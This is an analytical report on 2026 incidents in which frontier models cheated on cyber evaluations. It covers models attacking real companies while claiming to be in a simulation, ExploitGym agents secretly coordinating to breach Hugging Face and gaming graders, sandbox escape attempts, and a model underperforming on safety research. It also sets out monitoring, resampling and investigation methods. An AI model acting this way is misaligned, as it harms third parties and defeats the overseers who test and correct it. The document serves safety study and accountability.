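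The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating, a common behaviour in hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine that runs the test. AISI does not use the word to imply that the models intended to deceive anyone.

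It had a language model read each run and label both the whole run and individual actions. It refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Those examples may be easier to spot than the average case, since people had already spotted them.

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. CyberScoop lists them as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI showed their rates in a chart. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often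 it cheated, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

AISI describes its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases. This is right as long as misses outnumber false alarms. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The flagged share of runs is made up of real cases that the monitor detected and clean runs that it flagged by mistake. Solving for the real cases gives:

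true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the monitor detected 80% of cheating and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. A flagged share of 14.1% would then mean a true cheating rate of about 15.5%, and 7.8% would mean about 7.4%. Both corrections are small and do not change the conclusion that cheating was common.

Rates from different studies are harder to compare. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Model Cheats* that earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of runs. For their own study, they individually audited 1,518 runs by 22 models, and varied whether the prompt warned against cheating and how severely. Solutions to many Cybench tasks are online, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found agents looking them up. The rate in any study therefore depends on the tasks, the prompt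 and the agents' internet access, as well as the models.

### Why reviewers can only search for rare incidents

The same correction is useless for events as rare as Anthropic's. Suppose the true rate is 4 per 100,000 and reviewers believe that their search wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. If it actually flags 2.1%, the formula gives a rate of more than 130 per 100,000, over 30 times too high. If it flags 1.9%, the formula gives a negative rate. Reviewers would have to check an enormous number of flags to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to avoid such errors.

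Sampling does not help much either. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within five percentage points. But at 4 incidents per 100,000 runs, a random sample of 200 would have less than a 1% chance of containing any. To estimate such a rate to within half its value, reviewers would need to find about 16 incidents, which would mean reading about 375,000 runs without error.

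For rare events, the realistic aim is to find individual cases. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that the danger is real, so Kirgis and colleagues prioritize avoiding misses in such searches. A study of why agents fail must control both misses and false positives, because either can bias the answer.

In AISI's study, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked about cases the monitor had detected, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because the model determines when to reason in writing. A search that relies on confessions or suspicious reasoning would miss many of these cases, so it needs to examine the commands and their results too.

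The most serious case that AISI described triggered a security alert outside the transcripts. Testers had accidentally misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off the alert by running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

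## How Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed

Between July and September, Anthropic gave two different explanations of largely the same transcripts. On July 30, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools, and in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. According to this explanation, Claude attacked real companies because it thought they were part of the exercise, and that mistake was arguably reasonable because the prompt made a false statement about internet access. Anthropic did fault Mythos 5 for how far it went to publish its harmful package. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

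By August 31 Anthropic was blaming the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems, though it did not yet know whether the models had known they were on the real internet. In September it called the two problems biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. In July Anthropic had concluded from Claude's repeated statements about being in a simulation that Claude believed it was in one. It now said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

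Anthropic already had grounds for caution in July. In the system card for Mythos 5, a report released with the model in June, Anthropic had written that the model often showed awareness of being tested and did not always say so. AISI was more careful when it reported its own incident with the same model on August 4. Its researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

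### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that the package registry seemed to be on the real internet. In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and "not okay", but then concluded, fairly confidently, that it was in a simulation. It cited unfamiliar security certificates and the systems' 2026 date. Later, when outside scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

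In July Anthropic interpreted these passages as an honest mistake, but they are equally consistent with a model looking for a reason to continue. The chain of thought alone cannot show which explanation is right, and it also misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic tested. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-6 Astra model, according to a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI found that the model underperformed on safety research, and in most of the sessions where this happened, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

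Anthropic therefore tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

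The model could evidently recognise real systems. But the two percentages are not quite comparable, because the copies were asked directly, while the figure for the run counts only what the model volunteered. The copies also had not read the prompt that gave the model in the run a legitimate reason to distrust appearances.

That reason weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then sees an output that is twice as likely to come from a real system. The odds fall to about 50 to 1, so it is still sensible to treat the output as simulated. After seven such outputs, if they are independent, the odds favour reality, and Mythos 5 saw hundreds of them.

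However, they were not independent, because a replica of the internet good enough to fool the model once could fool it many times. Hacking exercises also often include realistic details. It is harder to excuse Mythos 5 for never systematically checking whether the internet was real, even after its plan had led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise was unlikely to require.

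### Asking questions at a paused point

Anthropic also cut off the transcript of the Mythos 5 run at many points, inserted a question from a person about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the model's answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero by the time the package was published.

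Evidence that the internet was real accumulated over that period, so a model that weighed it fairly should have become less sure that it was in a simulation. The early answers also suggest that Mythos 5 could recognize the danger when it chose its plan.

Other answers suggest that what the model told people depended on more than the evidence. When the researchers described a question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It retracted the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

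The method's weakness is that the wording of a question changes the answer. In another experiment, which started a few actions before the 88% peak, only 10% of answers from unedited reruns acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems. The difference is too large for either number to measure what the model believed. A question also prompts the model to think about something it might otherwise have ignored, so the answer may describe a view it formed only when asked.

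### Rerunning the model from an edited transcript

Resampling depends less on the model's account of itself. Researchers go back to a chosen point in the transcript, change something the model has just read, and rerun the model from there several times to see whether it acts differently.

In reruns, Anthropic made the environment look more obviously real or more obviously fake at two points before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. At the later point, signs that the environment was real increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. Its actions did not change significantly, and it took steps outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with either version. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

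This is the best evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless, because no one has to decide what the model sincerely believed. A person who demolishes a building they think may be occupied is reckless, even if they think it is probably empty.

In reruns where the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Apparently, the model would avoid a target it could not dismiss as simulated, but would not give up the task.

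Reminders of the rules worked only briefly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when the message was one turn old and in 40% when it was three turns old. It never stopped without the message. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to continue what it has recently been doing, and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

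Reruns have their own problems. An inserted line may not look like anything the real environment would produce, and in longer reruns another Claude model makes up the results of each command. The model being tested also starts with a history of aggressive actions that it may simply continue. An edit can show what changes behaviour from that point on, but not why the model reached that point. Because language models graded most of the outputs, Anthropic trusts differences between versions more than any single percentage.

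### Looking at the model's internal activity

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, which analyse the numerical activity inside a model as it processes text. One turns that activity into a paragraph of English. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that typically comes before a particular word.

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, activity associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of text positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages. Similarly, 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation had English descriptions indicating that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation.

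These results may reflect doubts that the model did not write down. But the difference in the first test is small, and the tool's written descriptions can contain made-up details. The tool also described some of the model's later answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this description might only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on. Anthropic calls the internal evidence weak and inconclusive.

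### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation

There are at least three possibilities. Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation because it misread the evidence. It may have doubted this but left its doubts out of its reasoning. Or it may have had no stable belief and produced whatever explanation suited the action it was about to take.

The line that stopped the original route is evidence against complete indifference, since a model that didn't care whether its targets were real would have had no reason to change course. The model answered private questions more frankly, which is consistent with concealed doubt. Its answers also shifted with wording and timing, which is consistent with having no stable belief. The question remains open. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about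 what it means for a model to believe something.

The closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's finding of bias concerns the same model in the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of that test for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, but never wrongly argued that a target was real, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in both directions, so this supports Anthropic's finding.

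One result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. AISI's researchers edited a summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and The Indian Express reports that the attack rate did not fall. In Anthropic's test, the unambiguous line had stopped the model from using the original route. The tests had different targets, and the placement of the information may also matter, because Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while a summary gets further from the latest output with each action.

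As of early December, no one outside Anthropic appears to have published a reanalysis of the Mythos 5 transcript that the company released, and METR does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation of the incidents.

### The other models' mistakes

In July Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might respond more appropriately, because the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. A single transcript could not have shown how likely the model was to stop, because it records only one outcome.

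The research model did spend about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was not. A separate copy, shown the evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% of it indicated a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. But unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted its bias when they questioned it.

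Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. When the researchers asked it at points during the attack whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no permission. Evidence that the company was a long-established business barely changed its behaviour. It acted against the site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading pages or data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

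The early version of Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident never described its environment as simulated either. In 87% of its reasoning steps, it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this run less closely, but the July explanation that Claude thought the internet was simulated fits only two of the four incidents well.

### Recreating the behaviour in simulation

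Seven runs are too few to measure how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built artificial scenarios in which an AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model had a hacking task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Researchers counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as planting harmful code or deceiving a person. In another scenario, the model could not finish ordinary technical work without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

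| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking scenario. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model across all the replications, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The newer models are not better in every respect. When Anthropic had Opus 5 continue the research model's transcript from just before the attacks on neighbouring systems began, Opus 5 almost never held back on the next turn.

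In every run where Mythos 5 did serious harm, it expressed the view that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It was right, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that harms people it has correctly identified as simulated might behave well towards real ones, and a model that behaves well may be doing so because it has noticed the test. The auditor was also pushing for bad behaviour, so the 82% figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would cause harm in ordinary use.

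Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. The July incidents support that advice, since Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems.

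### The search for a cause

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the failure common to the summer's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the models. Neither view conflicts with the finding of misalignment. An open connection made the harm possible, but a model that checked whether it had permission would not have caused it.

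The design of the tests also contributed. The original instructions gave the research model no penalty-free way to abandon a broken task. When Anthropic provided one, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It found mild cases, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The rate should have risen if training had been rewarding this reasoning, but Anthropic is unsure how the mild cases relate to the severe one, so the decline does not rule out training as a cause.

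In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by correctly noting that the website or application was simulated. Many training environments are simulations, so Anthropic thinks its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. Its safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between them. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now also calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

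A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the exercises reduce the behaviour, but it does not show that omitting them caused the incident. Most of Anthropic's older models scored higher than Mythos 5 on the same test, so a tendency to biased reasoning cannot by itself explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse in the hacking scenario.

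## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

A little over two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study it while its own staff were still working out what had happened. The outsiders had very little time, and OpenAI controlled most of the terms of their investigation, but they produced the most detailed public account of what the agents did. By contrast, nearly everything known about why Claude attacked real companies comes from Anthropic's own analysis.

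### The incident

On July 7 OpenAI restarted its tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to break into software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached private data and production systems. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI graded the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers would have passed. An unreleased research model powered about 95%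 of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model run without its usual classifiers, powered the rest.

### Seven questions and six days

On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

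The team made three visits, from July 29 to 31, on August 5 and 6, and on August 15 and 16. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The Indian Express reported that they could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

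By the end the team had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up its findings.

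The estimate of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. Another looked for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The investigators did not have time to review most of the final results of three other searches, including one for agents that evaded security checks.

### How the evidence grew

OpenAI originally planned a single visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts and around 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the complete board of some 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The complete board arrived late on the last day, and the investigators wrote in the draft they submitted on August 1 that they could not draw confident conclusions.

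OpenAI had chosen these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A set chosen that way will contain many agents that joined the attack and few that used the board for something else, so it cannot show what share of the agents took part.

The set was also far from complete. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which were about the attack. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated this with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

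On August 3 the investigators had proposed collecting a much broader set of data. They also offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the rest would take much longer. After the 30% estimate, OpenAI reconsidered and invited them back. For the third visit, it supplied all 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs by either model between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the main board. Some were already in the earlier set.

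With the larger set, the investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow projects involving hundreds of agents. They learned that a recurring word on the board was a name used by more than one agent, not a project phase as they had assumed. One of those agents had been assigning much of the work. The investigators also learned only then that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, though subtler changes could have escaped notice.

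Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If the work had ended on July 31 as planned, the public account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

### Checking that the record was nearly complete

The investigators tested the larger set with another random sample of 100 messages, again leaving out files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each message. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found only an agent that had probably written the message, usually because the transcript stopped early or had lost some activity when that agent's machine was reset. It could not trace the remaining message.

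Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are reasonable, with some uncertainty because the sample was only 100. The 95% interval for the first share has a lower bound of about 95%, and the interval for the second runs from about 86% to 97%.

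An agent that posted hundreds of messages was much more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted only one, so the check is better evidence about the share of activity than about the number of agents. It also covers only the main board. The agents had set up another board five hours earlier and sometimes passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through its internal service. The investigators thought this estimate was about right but did not examine it carefully.

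The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the known times tend to cluster, and estimates with none nearby could be off by hours.

### What the terms left out

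OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. The team saw one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the internal service and wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so some of the wiped messages may survive.

The dates excluded two important developments. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and on July 19 agents gained administrator control of a computer cluster inside OpenAI.

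The investigators also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model from edited transcripts, as Anthropic did to study Mythos 5. They could read what agents wrote when they joined the attack, but could not test what would have stopped them.

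Several broad questions were off the table:

- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents got into its systems;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from over 100 in the private version, so the published version paraphrases many of the rest. It also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. In return, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work and state at the front of the report whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI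 had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see where some of the gaps are, but they have to trust the investigators about how much the missing material matters.

### Relying on a model involved in the incident

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens has about 1.5 million words, which a person would need 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If that were the average length, reading all 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years.

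The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

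GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocuous description. The analysis agent described this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

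This could have made the agents seem better intentioned than they were. The investigators think it may also have made them seem more impressive and better coordinated. The message counts and quoted passages are probably the most reliable parts of the report, since people can check them fairly directly. The accounts of what agents were trying to do depend more on the model's summaries.

The investigators noticed no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but were not confident that they would have detected it. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from this model but thinks that will probably change with future models. Using a different developer's model would reduce the risk of a model covering for copies of itself, but would not prevent ordinary mistakes. The investigators say they could not have done a similar study in the time available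 without AI help.

### Critics of the terms and METR's reply

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

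Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and chief scientist at the policy research group AI Now Institute, objected more generally to the limits on access. She said that outsiders get access to systems in the nuclear and aviation industries, even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

METR responds partly that OpenAI widened the team's access twice and was forthcoming when the team asked for more data. This answers the complaint that the team saw too little of the week of the attack well, because by the end the team had nearly all of the main board's activity. It does not answer Shlegeris, because the extra visits filled in the record for July 7 to 13 but added nothing about the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on July 19.

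In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the team did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. The admission is to their credit, although readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

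The investigators had some leverage because they could publish the limitations of their evidence. OpenAI collected the larger set of transcripts after they had written that the smaller set probably contained less than half of the activity. OpenAI may just have wanted a better report, but it also had reason to avoid one that described its data as incomplete.

### OpenAI's own account

On August 26, the day the investigators published, OpenAI released a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside investigation informed OpenAI's account, but the investigators did not see that account before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI also retained CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

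The investigators' account and OpenAI's agree on the main events, but this is weaker corroboration than agreement between separate sources would be, because OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and then used their work. The accounts differ on some details. For example, the investigators describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14.

The accounts differ more in how they describe agents that refused. OpenAI quotes several that declined to take part or objected to a tactic, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could still hold. Wijk and colleagues also found such cases, but they found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could easily overestimate how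 common refusal was.

OpenAI's account covers a longer period, from May to July 19, and addresses causes that the outside investigators could not examine. OpenAI retrospectively reviewed its training records and found rising rates of elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents in a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI says this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the hacking tests.

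OpenAI and the investigators also both blame impossible tasks. OpenAI says that before the incident, none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The investigators cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. This estimate can be higher than the 22% that had gone unsolved because OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so a model could pass an "impossible" task by some other route.

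OpenAI's claims about its safeguards warrant more caution. It monitored the chains of thought in many of its training runs but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, it had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so this is not an independent test of the monitor.

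OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. This suggests that the results are a poor guide to how often the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would behave this way. The drop is less reassuring about future tests, because developers deliberately run them with reduced safeguards.

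The longer period also covers the warnings that OpenAI missed, which were the main news in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 security staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using an improvised board, and advised that the run could continue. But the leaders who handled the response to a service failure in early July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

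OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". No outsider has published a review of how OpenAI handled these signals, because the agreed terms excluded its detection and response.

### How METR wants investigations to work

On July 28, the day before it settled terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for much deeper investigations. As The Decoder summarised it, developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and thoroughly investigate the most serious ones. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents at several companies, so developers would have to choose which ones to investigate thoroughly.

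Investigators would first establish what happened, asking which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned changes would address its source. METR suggests that investigators could also remove parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changed.

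Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation resemble ones in the proposal, but the team had much less access than METR had asked for.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Nearly complete transcripts of main-board activity from July 7 to 13 |
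| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also said that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. It established within a month what the agents had done during the attack, but not why the research model did it so readily.

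### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic announced terms that are closer to METR's proposal. The eight-week agreement, which can be extended, gives METR wide access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore examine whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern, which the OpenAI terms did not allow.

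The four incidents are also easier to study. They involve seven runs, each by a single copy of Claude, and the longest transcripts have a couple of thousand actions. People could read all seven closely and use AI mainly to search the wider collection. METR would then depend less on a model's summaries than the team at OpenAI did.

The eight weeks following the announcement ended on November 4, but as of early December METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents. On November 5 it published the results of a separate 11-week investigation into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, but METR also interviewed employees and described unreleased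 models, so Anthropic was evidently willing to give METR extended access and let it publish sensitive results. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report that autumn. Working on three projects at Anthropic gives METR detailed knowledge of the company that few outsiders can match, but also more reason to stay on good terms with it.

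## One testing vendor, several developers, and other testers' incidents

Anthropic's search also led Irregular, the vendor that had built its tests, to find incidents at other developers. On July 27 Anthropic told Irregular that Claude had broken into real systems from Irregular's environments. Irregular went through its logs and found that models from several other clients had done the same. It notified OpenAI on July 29 and says it told all the developers concerned in late July. There is no public sign that OpenAI, Meta or Google already knew.

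### A made-up name and an open connection

According to Irregular, the test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in the company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that invented names don't belong to real businesses, but this time they missed a little-known website that used the name.

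The prompt gave the models the company's name and the practice target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs, they attacked that target, as intended. In a handful, they attacked the real website, which they could reach because the environment had internet access. One model also went to another site with a similar name and found publicly posted login details there.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had used a basic security flaw to get into the real website. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for its finding that the model then found login details and used them to operate the site. In a similar case, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of Meta's models broke into a real company whose website had the fictional company's name. Meta said Irregular had wrongly allowed the model onto the internet.

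The open connection was the more important of the two faults. The name would have done no harm in a sealed environment, but a model with internet access could have attacked somebody else even if the name had been unique.

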